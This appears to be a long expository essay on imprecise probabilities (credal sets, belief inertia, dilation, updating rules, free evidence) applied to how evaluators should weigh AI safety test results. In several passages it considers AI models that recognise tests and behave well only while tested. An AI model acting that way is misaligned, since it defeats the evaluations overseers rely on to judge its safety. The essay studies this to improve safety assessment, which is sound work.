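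The evaluator updates on a finding by applying Bayes' rule to each member of the set separately. Members that assigned the finding a probability of zero drop out, because Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. The new lower and upper probabilities are the extremes among the remaining members. This procedure is the generalised Bayes rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes it as the standard assumption about how sets of probabilities change.

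The evaluator has to keep track of the members of the set as well as the bounds, because the bounds don't show how the probabilities depend on each other. Daniel Ellsberg's well-known urn, which Levi (1985) uses as an illustration in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, and the probabilities of black and yellow can each be anything from 0 to 2/3. In every member of the set, the probabilities of black and yellow add up to 2/3, so they can't both be 2/3, but the ranges alone don't show this.

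### How a credal set differs from a margin of error

A credal set looks like a confidence interval, but its bounds carry no guarantee about repeated sampling. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value of a quantity in 95% of repeated samples. An evaluator who puts P(R) between 0.5 and 0.95 is not estimating a true value of P(R), since the category is either reliable or not.

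On Levi's view, every probability in a credal set is permissible for working out which option has the best expected result. He contrasts this with a "black box" reading, on which the evaluator has one exact probability that nobody, including the evaluator, can measure precisely, and the set is a list of guesses about it. On Levi's view, the evaluator may understand their own mind perfectly well and still judge that, on this evidence, any definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

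Many people offered bets on the urn prefer red to black, but also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse. If these people had one exact but hidden probability function, at least one of their preferences would be a mistake. If they have a credal set instead, each bet is better under some of the probability functions in the set, so they may reasonably choose the bet with known odds both times. Some economists instead attribute the pattern to a habit of suspecting that whoever offers a bet has an advantage.

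A probability distribution over probabilities also differs from a credal set, because it gives each candidate a weight. The weighted candidates can then be averaged into a single number. An evaluator who spread belief evenly over reliability priors from 0.5 to 0.95 would have a P(R) of 0.725. The members of a credal set have no weights, so nothing in the set makes 0.725 a better summary than 0.6.

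### Balanced evidence and scarce evidence

The main motive for using sets is that a single probability can hide how much evidence there is. Hill (2019) imagines two urns, each with 100 balls that are either black or white. You have drawn two balls with replacement from the first urn, and one was black. You have drawn a million from the second in the same way, and half were black. A precise Bayesian may assign a probability of 1/2 to the next ball being black for both urns. John Maynard Keynes pointed out in 1921 that evidence has a weight as well as a balance, and the evidence from the second urn has the same balance but far more weight.

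Likewise, a reliability prior of 0.8 does not show how much evidence supports it. It could come from a record in which 800 of 1,000 comparable categories proved reliable, or from an evaluator who knows very little but thinks the tests look fairly good. The calculation for the pass and U is the same in both cases. A credal set can represent the first case with the single value 0.8 and the second with a wide range.

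Defenders of precise probabilities reply that new evidence affects the two urns differently. If someone began by treating all mixtures as equally likely, one more black ball would raise the probability of black from 0.5 to about 0.6 for the first urn and barely change it for the second. So a precise model doesn't lose the information altogether. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this difference gives no reason to prefer a bet on the second urn now, and many people think that such a preference is reasonable.

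The width of the range is a poor measure of the weight of evidence. Two equally trustworthy witnesses who disagree about which way a coin is biased provide more evidence than no witnesses at all, but the range may be just as wide. New information can even widen the range no matter what it shows, an effect called dilation.

James Joyce, a philosopher who defends credal sets on these grounds, suggested thinking of the set as a committee whose members each have exact opinions. The evaluator definitely believes only what all the members agree on. The three evaluators with reliability priors of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 could form such a committee, with a single undecided person holding all three views. For Joyce, the committee should include every probability function compatible with the evidence. Levi used sets more to represent conflict. He held that a person can be torn between opinions, as a group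 can, and need not resolve the conflict before acting.

Levi also required a credal set to contain every weighted average of its members, which can introduce dependence that is absent from the members being averaged. Suppose X and Y are independent under two members, one giving each a probability of 1/3 and the other giving each 2/3. The equal-weight average gives X and Y a probability of 1/2 each and a joint probability of 5/18, whereas independence would require 1/4. This matters for safety evidence because the standard calculation assumes that S and R are independent. Averaging preserves that independence in the running example only because every member gives S the same starting probability.

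### The running example with ranges

Suppose the evaluator allows any reliability prior from 0.5 to 0.95 instead of choosing one. The evaluator is also unsure how damaging the study is, and allows U to be between two and ten times as probable if the category is unreliable as if it is reliable. The credal set contains every combination of prior and likelihood ratio in these ranges. In every member, P(S) starts at 0.7 and *a* is 0.9. All these figures are invented.

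After the pass, P(S) lies between 0.831 and 0.981. The study then has the following effect on the four most extreme members.

| Member (invented figures) | P(S) after the pass | P(R) after U alone | P(S) after the pass and U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.5, ratio 10 | 0.831 | 0.091 | 0.722 |
| Prior 0.5, ratio 2 | 0.831 | 0.333 | 0.784 |
| Prior 0.95, ratio 10 | 0.981 | 0.655 | 0.879 |
| Prior 0.95, ratio 2 | 0.981 | 0.905 | 0.964 |

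P(R) now lies between 0.091 and 0.905, and P(S) between 0.722 and 0.964. The lower bound comes from the member with the lowest reliability prior and the highest ratio, which makes the study most damaging, and the upper bound from the member with the highest prior and the lowest ratio. All other members fall in between, because P(S) always rises with the reliability prior and falls with the ratio. The precise evaluator's P(S) of 0.831 is one of these intermediate values.

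The study widened the range from 0.150 to 0.243. Had the evaluator fixed the ratio at 4, P(S) would lie between 0.749 and 0.936, a width of 0.187, so roughly two fifths of the widening comes from the uncertain prior and three fifths from uncertainty about the ratio. The split depends on the value chosen. At 10, the range would be 0.722 to 0.879, hardly wider than before the study, and nearly all the widening would come from uncertainty about the ratio. The split matters because researchers have more hope of narrowing the range for the ratio than for the prior. They could measure how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test, the figure cheema complained was missing from developers' reports.

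In every member of the set, the study lowers P(S) by between 0.017 and 0.156 but leaves it above 0.7, so the pass remains some evidence of safety. The probability that the system is unsafe ranges from 0.036 to 0.278. P(S) is above 0.9 in some members but not in others, so the evaluator has no definite opinion on whether it is.

### Are the bounds arbitrary too?

One objection is that the evaluator has replaced one made-up number with four. Nothing about the tests requires a lower limit of 0.5 for the reliability prior instead of 0.4, or an upper limit of 10 for the ratio instead of 20. There is also no good reason to start with an exact value for P(S). If P(S) can start anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, the final range grows to between 0.625 and 0.979. Other ways of building a set have the same problem. The contamination classes of robust statistics, for instance, start from one chosen function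 and add departures from it up to a certain size, which somebody must also choose.

In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder considers whether a friend who loves spicy food will eat an extraordinarily hot curry tonight. A probability of 0.001 seems too low and 0.9 too high, but no fact about the friend marks the exact point at which a probability becomes unreasonable. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga mentions the suggestion that the interval of probabilities should have vague boundaries. Vague boundaries probably match how people think, but they give an evaluator nothing definite to calculate with.

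When bounds are arbitrary, a developer can also choose ones that serve its own interests. By setting the lowest reliability prior at 0.7 and the highest ratio at 5, it would raise the lower probability of S from 0.722 to 0.780, again without running a test.

One reply is that readers can accept a range without sharing the evaluator's exact inputs. Someone whose own reliability prior is 0.6, and who thinks U is seven times as probable if the tests are broken, has no reason to accept the precise evaluator's 0.831. But they can accept the range, because it contains their own figure of 0.743. Moderate changes to the bounds may also matter little. Widening the reliability prior to between 0.4 and 0.97 changes the final range only to between 0.715 and 0.978. The lower end moves less because it is already close to 0.7, the value that would result from total distrust of the tests.

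Vallinder considers another reply, which is to admit that the choice is partly a matter of taste. Every evaluator who wants to learn anything must go beyond the evidence, and one who reports a range goes less far than one who reports a number. But as Vallinder warns, this gives up much of the advantage over ordinary subjective Bayesians, who had always said that the prior was partly a personal choice.­

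### Why total ignorance never narrows

An evaluator who avoids choosing bounds by including every reliability prior strictly between 0 and 1 can never learn whether the tests work. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

Suppose that U is four times as probable if the category is unreliable as if it is reliable, so that every member divides its odds on R by four. For any final probability between 0 and 1, multiplying its odds by four gives the odds of a starting probability that is also between 0 and 1, and some member began there. For example, the member that began at 0.8 (odds of 4) ends at 0.5 (odds of 1). The members therefore still cover the whole range after the study, even though every member has lowered its P(R).

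In the running example, P(S) would then lie between 0.7 and 1 after the pass, and still would after a hundred studies like U. Joyce accepts such results. He argues that someone with no view about how data should change their opinion lacks something that learning requires.

Peter Walley, whose 1991 book is the standard treatment of imprecise probabilities, was not troubled either. He regarded complete ignorance as a rather trivial state and noted that priors close to it can still give reasonable results. The example supports this. If P(R) starts between 0.01 and 0.99 and the ratio is 4, P(S) lies between 0.702 and 0.996 after the pass. One study lowers the upper bound only to 0.985, but five independent studies narrow the range to 0.700 to 0.721.

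However, this brings back the arbitrary bounds. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* objects that the evidence doesn't determine how much to trim from each end. If the evaluator starts with an upper limit of 0.999 instead of 0.99, the upper probability of S after five studies is 0.829 instead of 0.721. The paper recommends Henry Kyburg's theory to people who want evidence alone to settle their beliefs. Kyburg treated a probability as an objective feature of an argument from evidence to conclusion, and based it on known frequencies, which are missing for a new category of tests.

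### Stubborn members

Vallinder proved that trimming the extremes is sometimes not enough. In his example, a coin of unknown bias lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips, which looks like very strong evidence that it is nearly fair. The credal set includes only members that start with a probability of heads inside some interval that stops short of 0 and 1, and that don't rule out any range of biases in advance. Yet after the flips, for every value in that interval, some member still assigns that probability to heads on the next flip, and the same would be true after any other sequence of heads and tails.

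A formula in Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, shows how this can happen. Suppose that a member starts with a probability γ that the coin will land heads. After *s* heads in *n* flips, its probability for the next flip is

(λγ + *s*) / (λ + *n*)

where λ measures stubbornness. It works like a number of imaginary earlier flips, of which a share γ landed heads. A member with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1,000,000 is still at about 0.8996 after the 1,000 real flips. It will come round eventually, as every such member does, but at any given time there are others with an even larger λ that have hardly moved.

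Bradley concludes that the evaluator should exclude the stubborn members instead of the extreme ones. With a maximum value of λ, the lower and upper probabilities after *n* flips are *s* / (*n* + λ) and (*s* + λ) / (*n* + λ), and both approach the true rate as flips accumulate. Walley had already developed this approach, the imprecise Dirichlet model, which lets the evaluator begin with the whole range from 0 to 1 and still learn.

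In the invented case where tests caught 19 of 20 planted flaws, a maximum of 2 puts the probability of catching the next one between 0.864 and 0.955, and a maximum of 20 puts it between 0.475 and 0.975. Bradley says that the choice of maximum reflects how much risk of error a person will accept in forming beliefs, and that no rule of rationality should settle it. That is reasonable, but a regulator and a developer may well accept different amounts of this risk.

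In the running example, the lower limit of 2 on the likelihood ratio serves the same purpose as the maximum on λ. It guarantees that each independent study at least halves the odds on R for every member of the set, so five studies would bring P(S) to between 0.700 and 0.795. If the evaluator also allowed a ratio of 1, the member with that ratio and a reliability prior of 0.95 would never change, and the upper bound would stay at 0.981 regardless of the number of studies. An evaluator who wants to learn from undercutting results therefore has to rule out in advance the view that they are uninformative.

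Vallinder thinks the problem extends far beyond coins. If a credal set must contain every probability function compatible with the evidence, then before someone has any evidence, their set must contain nearly every function. Almost every claim about the world would then start with the full range from 0 to 1 and keep it until the evidence logically proved or refuted the claim. Bradley replies that people are almost never so ignorant. They know, for instance, that a series of flips comes from the same coin. Evaluators likewise have some idea of how test recognition could spoil a test, which justifies a ratio above 1, though how far above 1 is still a judgement.

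### Dropping members that predicted badly

Another proposal, from several philosophers and statisticians, is to change the updating rule so that it removes members of the set that gave a finding too low a probability. Under the generalised Bayes rule, members that gave the finding almost no probability count as much afterwards as those that gave it a high one.

In the version of the example where P(R) starts between 0.5 and 0.95, U has a probability of 0.12 if the category is unreliable and 0.03 if it is reliable. The member of the set with the lowest prior P(R) therefore gives U a probability of 0.075, and the member with the highest gives it 0.0345. If the evaluator discards every member that gave U a probability below 0.04, the set loses those with a prior P(R) above 0.889, and the upper probability of S after the pass and U falls from 0.936 to 0.883.

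Vallinder lists the rule's drawbacks. The result can depend on the order of the findings, which it never does under Bayes' rule. The figure of 0.883 assumes that the evaluator learns U first. If the pass comes first, it slightly lowers each member's P(R), so a few more members clear the threshold when U arrives, and the upper probability is 0.900. The rule can also eliminate every member of the set, as U would with a threshold of 0.08 if it came first. Someone like Joyce, who wants the set to contain everything the evidence allows, would object to dropping even one member that the evidence has not refuted.

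Another weakness is that the threshold of 0.04 would eliminate nobody if U had probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, even though U would be equally strong evidence about the tests.

Comparing members with each other avoids this problem. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed keeping only the members that gave the evidence the highest probability. In the example, that leaves only the most sceptical member, so one study would reduce a wide range of opinion to a single P(S) of 0.749. A less strict rule would also keep members that gave the evidence nearly the highest probability, but the evaluator would have to choose the cutoff.

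### A hierarchical prior instead

A hierarchical prior is a more gradual way to favour the reliability priors that predict well. The evaluator puts a probability distribution over the possible reliability priors and updates it too, so priors that gave the finding a higher probability gain weight and the others lose it. No prior has to be removed from the set, the order of findings doesn't matter, and belief inertia disappears as long as the distribution gives the better priors some initial weight.

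The drawback is that the range disappears as well. When the evaluator judges a single category, with a known likelihood ratio for U, only the average of the distribution affects P(S). Any distribution with an average of 0.8 leads to 0.831 after the pass and U, whether it spans 0.5 to 0.95 or is concentrated on 0.8. The extra level helps when the evaluator has records of other categories to learn from, but without them it gives the same answer as a simple guess.

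Somebody also has to choose the distribution, and spreading belief "evenly" doesn't settle the choice. Bradley discusses a standard puzzle about a factory that makes cubic boxes with sides of up to two metres. If you spread belief evenly over the length of a side, the probability that the next box has sides of at most one metre is 1/2. If you spread it evenly over the area of a face, the probability of the same outcome is 1/4. The reliability prior raises the same problem. With the ratio fixed at 4, spreading belief evenly over probabilities from 0.5 to 0.95 gives a P(S) of 0.802 after the pass and U, while spreading it evenly over the corresponding odds, from 1 to 19, gives 0.871. These figures are again invented. The imprecise Dirichlet model, which uses a set of probabilities, gives consistent answers when someone relabels or merges the categories of outcome. No single probability function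 can do this in general, and Bradley counts this in favour of sets.

Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, tried to combine the two approaches. They put a credal set over the members of the first credal set, another over that one, and so on, including every possible probability function at each higher level. In their example, an urn holds 100 red, blue and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Each member of the first set is based on a particular mixture, so drawing a red ball and replacing it doesn't change the probability that member gives to red on the next draw. At the second level, almost all members give red a higher probability after the draw.

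They conjectured that, as the levels go up, almost all members approach an even distribution over the original set. The probability of a second red ball would then rise from 1/3 to just over 1/2. Their simulations supported the conjecture, but they had no proof. What counts as an even distribution also depends on how one measures the distance between probability functions, and they chose the measure that seemed most intuitive. For reliability priors between 0.5 and 0.95, that measure is the difference between the two priors, so if the conjecture holds, the evaluator would end up with a single reliability prior of 0.725 and a P(S) of 0.802.

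## When new information widens the range whatever it shows

In the running example, the undercutting result U widened the evaluator's ranges, which makes sense because the evaluator didn't know exactly how damaging U was. Dilation is stranger, because the evaluator can know in advance that a study will widen the range for a claim, however the study turns out. Some philosophers think dilation shows that using sets of probabilities is a mistake, and it can give an evaluator a reason to avoid free evidence.

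### Dilation and ordinary widening

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, made the first systematic study of the effect. In its strict form, an observation dilates a claim if, for every outcome the observation could have,

lower probability after < lower probability before ≤ upper probability before < upper probability after

The new range therefore has to extend past the old one at both ends for every outcome. A range that widens but no longer covers all of the old one has not dilated.

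U does not dilate R, the claim that the category of tests is reliable. Suppose U has a probability of 0.03 if the category is reliable and anywhere from 0.06 to 0.30 if it is unreliable, which gives the ratios of 2 to 10 from the earlier example.

| Invented figures | Lowest P(R) | Highest P(R) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| If researchers find U | 0.091 | 0.905 |
| If they do not | 0.508 | 0.963 |

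The range is much wider after U, but its upper end has dropped. Without U, it is wider by less than 0.01, and its lower end has risen. Under every member of the set, U counts against the tests and its absence counts slightly in their favour, with only the size of the effect varying between members.

### A finding that could count either way

Dilation can occur when new information would raise P(S) under some members of the set and lower it under others. Suppose the evaluator has good grounds for a P(S) of exactly 0.7 and is about to learn whether the model mentions being tested during a new exercise. It is hard to say whether a mention would be evidence for or against safety. Training that makes a model open about its reasoning might also make it safer, and then safe models would mention tests more often. But a model that behaves well only under test has to recognise tests, and if that recognition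 appears in what it writes, unsafe models would mention tests more often.

The evaluator's credal set contains one member for each of these views.

| Member (invented figures) | Chance of a mention if safe | Chance of a mention if unsafe | P(S) after a mention | P(S) after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.824 | 0.571 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.538 | 0.803 |

A mention changes the evaluator's probability from exactly 0.7 to a range of 0.54 to 0.82, and silence changes it to a range of 0.57 to 0.80. Either result leaves the evaluator with a less definite opinion about safety, and the evaluator can work this out without running the exercise.

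Neither member has reasoned badly. The first expects a mention with probability 0.51, and its two possible values of P(S), weighted by the probability it gives each outcome, average to 0.7. The second member's values also average to 0.7. The low values of 0.54 and 0.57 come from different members, so no member would lower P(S) under both outcomes.

The imprecision also existed before the exercise, when the probability that the system is safe *and* mentions the test was 0.42 for the first member and 0.21 for the second. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about a similar case, a claim can have a precise probability while its combinations with other claims have imprecise ones. Once the outcome is known, the members' disagreement about those combinations affects their probabilities for S.

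Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, discuss a more extreme case from Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in an unknown way. Each toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but the second might always match the first or always differ from it. If you learn only that the second toss landed heads, your probability that the first did too widens from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Learning that the second landed tails would have the same effect. Pedersen and Wheeler consider this reasonable because you can't rule out either kind of dependence. The same defence applies to the mention, since the evaluator does not know how the mention is connected to safety.

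### What dilation requires

Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that an observation can dilate a claim only if the credal set leaves open whether the two are independent. More exactly, if the set includes its end points and all weighted averages of its members, dilation requires that for each outcome the set has a member under which the outcome and the claim are independent. Neither member in the table meets this condition, but their equal-weight average does, because it gives a mention a probability of 0.45 whether or not the system is safe.

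If dilation occurs, any member that ends up with the lowest probability for the claim must have treated the outcome as evidence against it, and any member that ends up with the highest must have treated it as evidence in favour. A further theorem guarantees dilation if, for every outcome, some member that *started* with the lowest probability treats the outcome as evidence against the claim and some member that started with the highest treats it as evidence in favour. The mention satisfies this condition because both members start at 0.7 and disagree about the direction of both outcomes.

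An evaluator can therefore rule out dilation by knowing that the finding is independent of the claim, or by knowing whether it counts for or against the claim. The second kind of knowledge rules out dilation of R in the running example, because every member of the set makes U at least twice as probable if the tests are unreliable as if they are reliable. Suppose the evaluator lowered that minimum ratio from 2 to 0.5, allowing that U might be evidence that the tests are reliable. P(R) would then range from 0.091 to 0.974 if U were observed, and from 0.496 to 0.963 if it were not. Both ranges contain the original 0.5 to 0.95, so the study would dilate R.

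Pedersen and Wheeler tried to replace these separate conditions with a single one that would hold exactly when dilation occurs. They proposed that dilation occurs exactly when, for each outcome, all members that end up close to the lowest probability for the claim treat the outcome as evidence against the claim, and all members that end up close to the highest treat it as evidence in favour.

Meeting Pedersen and Wheeler's condition does not guarantee dilation, as Nielsen and Stewart (2021) showed in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*. Their example uses two probability functions and their weighted averages, which give the claim a starting range of 0.25 to 0.625. The observation meets the condition, but only one of its two outcomes widens the range at both ends, to 0.056 to 0.923. The other moves it to 0.273 to 0.833, which does not contain the original range. In their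 proof, Pedersen and Wheeler had confused a member's probability for the claim before the outcome with its probability afterwards. A stronger version that they published in 2015 fails on the same example.

The error affects only one direction of the claim, so dilation still implies the condition, and Seidenfeld and Wasserman's theorems are unaffected. In 1994 they also published an exact condition for observations with two outcomes. An evaluator with a small model can detect dilation without these theorems by calculating the range after each outcome and comparing it with the original. The theorems explain why dilation occurs, and so what the evaluator would have to find out to prevent it.

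### White's coin and the reflection principle

The philosopher Roger White devised the best-known argument that dilation discredits credal sets. In his example, someone knows whether a claim, X, is true, but you have no idea. They take a fair coin and paint over both sides. If X is true, they write "X" on the heads side and "not X" on the tails side. If X is false, they do the reverse. They toss the coin, and it lands with "X" showing. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

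Before the toss, your probability of heads was 1/2. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true, so your probability of heads should equal your probability of X. If your credal set for X covers everything between 0 and 1, your range for heads is now just as wide. The result "not X" would have widened it equally, because your probability of heads would then be one minus your probability of X.

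White finds this absurd. You know that the coin is fair, and you seem to learn nothing about how it landed from the word on its upper side. White also appeals to the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen formulated for single probabilities. Under this principle, your present probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have after learning more. So if you already know what your future opinion will be, you should hold it now. In White's case, you know that your range for heads will soon be 0 to 1, so the principle implies that it should be 0 to 1 already. But you would then be ignoring the fact that the coin is fair.

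James Joyce, who defends credal sets, denies that the word tells you nothing. Pedersen and Wheeler report his distinction between an event that is uninformative about another because the two are independent and one that is uninformative because they interact in an unknown way. The word "X" would be strong evidence of heads to someone nearly certain of X, and of tails to someone nearly certain that X is false. It is irrelevant only to someone whose probability for X is exactly 1/2. Treating it as irrelevant therefore means assigning a precise probability to a claim you know nothing about, which credal sets were meant to avoid.

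The argument from reflection also depends on comparing ranges alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each member of the set satisfies the principle. A member that gives X a probability of 0.9 will give heads 0.9 after "X" and 0.1 after "not X", which average to 1/2. Both outcomes lead to the same range for heads, but with different members at the top, so the resulting states of belief differ.

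Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, accepts that you should defer to your better-informed future self, but rejects the version of reflection that requires your current range to match your future one. Molinari proposes two weaker principles of deference instead, and proves that people with credal sets always defer to their informed selves in these senses. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that Joyce's account leads to inconsistent beliefs when combined with van Fraassen's reflection principle. On Topey's view, defenders of credal sets must either find a compelling reason to reject reflection or accept a precise probability in White's case.

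Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each half right. In their version, someone tosses a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, then announces only whether they match. They agree with Joyce that the announcement and the fair toss are not independent, but they think you may reasonably treat the announcement as irrelevant to the fair toss and keep your probability of heads at 1/2. Irrelevance is always mutual with a single probability function but need not be with credal sets, so the result of the fair toss can still dilate your probability that the coins match. They call dilation "improper" when the credal set fails to represent something you know about how two events are related.

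The drawback of this solution is that you have to build your credal set one way to learn from the announcement and another way to learn from the toss. Pedersen and Wheeler support the solution with a betting game in which you guess how the fair coin landed, and money changes hands only when the coins match. If you choose your guesses by tossing another fair coin, you break even on average whatever the bias of the unknown coin. But random guesses would also break even on average against a coin that everyone knew landed heads nine times in ten. So the game shows that guessing at random is safe, but not that 1/2 is the right probability.

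Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum offer a different diagnosis, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In White's case, you in effect learn that the coin landed heads if and only if X. People have poor intuitions about learning "if and only if" statements even when all their probabilities are precise, so the strangeness may have little to do with credal sets. That is plausible for White's coin, but it does not explain dilation in general, because other cases don't involve learning such a statement. In Walley's case, you learn how the second toss landed, and in the safety example, the evaluator learns whether the model mentioned the test.

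Joyce's reply fits the safety example best. Pedersen and Wheeler's method would keep P(S) at 0.7 only if the evaluator had grounds to treat mentions of tests as irrelevant, and there are none. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessors but was better at recognising them, so even the absence of a mention is hard to interpret.

### Other ways to update

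The range might not dilate under a different updating rule. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) compares the generalised Bayes rule, which updates each member separately, with Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule. To get the new upper probability, Dempster's rule takes the highest probability that any member gives to the claim and the finding together, and divides it by the highest probability that any member gives to the finding. The Geometric rule does the same with the lowest probabilities to get the new lower probability. Each rule gets its other bound by applying the same calculation to the claim's negation and subtracting the result from one.

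Gong and Meng illustrate the difference with an old puzzle about three prisoners. One of A, B and C, chosen at random, will receive a pardon, and the other two will die. A asks the guard to name one of the others who will die, and the guard, who cannot lie, names B. If C is the lucky one, the guard had to name B. If A is, the guard could have named either, and A does not know how the guard would choose. If the guard would name B with probability δ in that case, A's chance of a pardon is now

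δ / (1 + δ)

which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. It would have the same range if the guard had named C. The generalised Bayes rule therefore dilates A's chance from exactly 1/3 to between 0 and 1/2.

Whichever name A hears, Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 and the Geometric rule gives exactly 0. These answers are more precise, but neither rule is consistent across the two names. Under Dempster's rule, A's chance would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 either way, so A could become more hopeful just by asking. In effect, the rule assumes that a guard free to name either prisoner would always choose the one A heard, but the same guard can't always choose B and also always choose C.

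Gong and Meng call this pattern sure loss, because it exposes a person to bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose that A pays 0.60 before asking for a ticket worth 1 if A dies, which looks like a bargain when that has a probability of 2/3. After the guard answers, A pays 0.45 for a ticket worth 1 if A receives the pardon, which also looks like a bargain at a probability of 1/2. A has now spent 1.05 on two tickets, of which exactly one will pay 1. (The prices are invented.)

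The alternative rules can also produce contraction, where the new range falls strictly inside the old one whatever the outcome. That sounds welcome, but if every possible answer would narrow the range, it is hard to see why one should have to ask the question first. Gong and Meng give an example with made-up polling data from an American election with two candidates. Some people in the poll answered only one of its two questions, about their vote and their party, and some answered neither. The probability that a voter supports a given candidate therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Learning the voter's party, whichever it is, has these effects:

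| Updating rule | New range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes | 0.17 to 0.83 | Dilation |
| Dempster's | 0.29 to 0.71 | Dilation |
| Geometric | 0.33 to 0.67 | Contraction |

They prove that when an observation has two possible outcomes and one of the two alternative rules dilates a claim, the other contracts it. The generalised Bayes rule never contracts a claim or causes sure loss, but its ranges are always at least as wide as those from the other two rules.

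These theorems cover a restricted class of credal sets that excludes the set in the mention example, but the puzzle's lesson still applies to safety evidence. An evaluator who sees only the results a developer chose to publish is in much the same position as A, because what those results show depends on how the developer chose them. A rule that gives a narrow range in such a case relies on an assumption about how the results were selected. Gong and Meng therefore treat the choice of rule as a judgement about how the finding came about. They add that dilation should worry people who want a range to close in on a true value, but is much less troubling for people who use the range to set betting prices, since a wider range only makes them decline some bets.

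### Paying to avoid a free study

However, staying out of a bet can be a problem for someone who must decide whether to release a system. Suppose the evaluator follows the lower-bound rule and accepts the safety claim only if its lower probability is at least 0.6. At present, P(S) is exactly 0.7, so the evaluator accepts the claim. The lower probability would be 0.54 after a mention and 0.57 after silence, so the evaluator would reject the claim either way.

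An evaluator who foresees that new information will widen the range whatever it shows has a reason not to look at it. A developer who wants approval has a stronger reason, and might decide not to record mentions at all.

The reversal depends on how much the members differ. If the chances of a mention were 0.5 and 0.4 instead of 0.6 and 0.3, with the two members again assigning them in opposite order, the lower probability would be about 0.65 after a mention and 0.66 after silence, and the evaluator would accept the claim in both cases.

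Evaluators who use precise probabilities never have this problem. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected value can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. Evidence is free in this sense if learning it does not itself change what the outcomes are worth. The ending of a novel you are reading is not free, because learning it can make the rest of the book less enjoyable.

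Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain the idea behind the proof. If you decide without the evidence, you must choose one option for all cases and get its average value. If you look first, you can choose the best option in each case and get the average of the best values. The second average can't be lower than the first, and it is higher if some outcome would change your choice for the better.

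The safety example shows how this fails for a credal set. Suppose releasing a safe system is worth 2, releasing an unsafe one is worth −3, and not releasing is worth 0. Release then has a positive expected value exactly when P(S) is above 0.6.

| Expected value (invented figures) | Release without the study | Run the study, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| First member alone | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Second member alone | 0.50 | 0.62 |
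| Both, under the lower-bound rule | 0.50 | 0 |

The first member would release the system only after a mention, and the second only after silence. Each would gain from the study, as Good's theorem implies. But an evaluator who applies the lower-bound rule to both would refuse release after either outcome. This evaluator would give up as much as 0.50 to avoid a study that every committee member wants.

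Bradley and Steele's example uses two urns, each holding ten marbles. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but you don't know how they are divided between the urns. Someone will toss a fair coin to choose an urn, then draw a marble from it. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Black has a probability of 1/2, so the bet has an expected value of 1. If you learn which urn was chosen, the probability of black dilates to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. Someone who always picks the option with the best worst-case expected value would then refuse the bet and get nothing. Beforehand, that person would therefore pay any fee below 1 to avoid learning which urn it was.

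The lower-bound rule works the same way, because it depends only on the worst member of the set. Bradley and Steele report that Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that people with credal sets may in effect pay to avoid free evidence. Good's theorem therefore does not hold for them.

An evaluator who could commit in advance to releasing the system whatever the study showed would lose nothing by running the study. But the rule will recommend refusing release once the result is in, and an evaluator who reasons backwards from that later choice will foresee this.

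Bradley and Steele respond by recommending a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option is better according to every member. After a mention, releasing the system has an expected value of 1.12 for the first member and −0.31 for the second, while not releasing it is worth 0 for both. Neither option is better according to both members, so the rule permits both. Bradley and Steele prove that this rule always permits people to accept free evidence and never requires them to pay to avoid it. The rule may still permit them to pay, so it only partly solves the problem. They add that, according to earlier work, no rule for credal sets does better on this point.

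This helps an evaluator who wants to run the study, but it doesn't help them decide whether to release the system afterwards. It also permits release when P(S) is 0.54 for one member, and a regulator may have adopted the lower-bound rule specifically to prevent that.

Evidence about what mentions mean would help under either rule. Part of cheema's complaint about developers' figures on evaluation awareness was that they do not show which way it changes behaviour. If researchers established that the first member is right, a mention would raise P(S) to 0.82 and silence would lower it to 0.57. The evaluator would then accept the claim after a mention and reject it after silence, and would have no reason to avoid the study.

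## When the model leaves out the true explanation

Every calculation so far has assumed that the true explanation is on the evaluator's list. In the running example, the list has only two explanations, that the tests work perfectly or that they pass systems at random. A credal set can include many probability distributions over these two explanations, but none of them gives any probability to a third. If tests can go wrong in some other way, an evaluator can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still become confident of something false.

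### Why a missing hypothesis is worse than a bad prior

A statistical model is misspecified if its hypotheses don't include the true explanation. Leaving a hypothesis out amounts to giving it a prior of zero. Evidence can correct other bad priors, even tiny ones, but Bayes' rule works by multiplication, so a prior of zero stays at zero.

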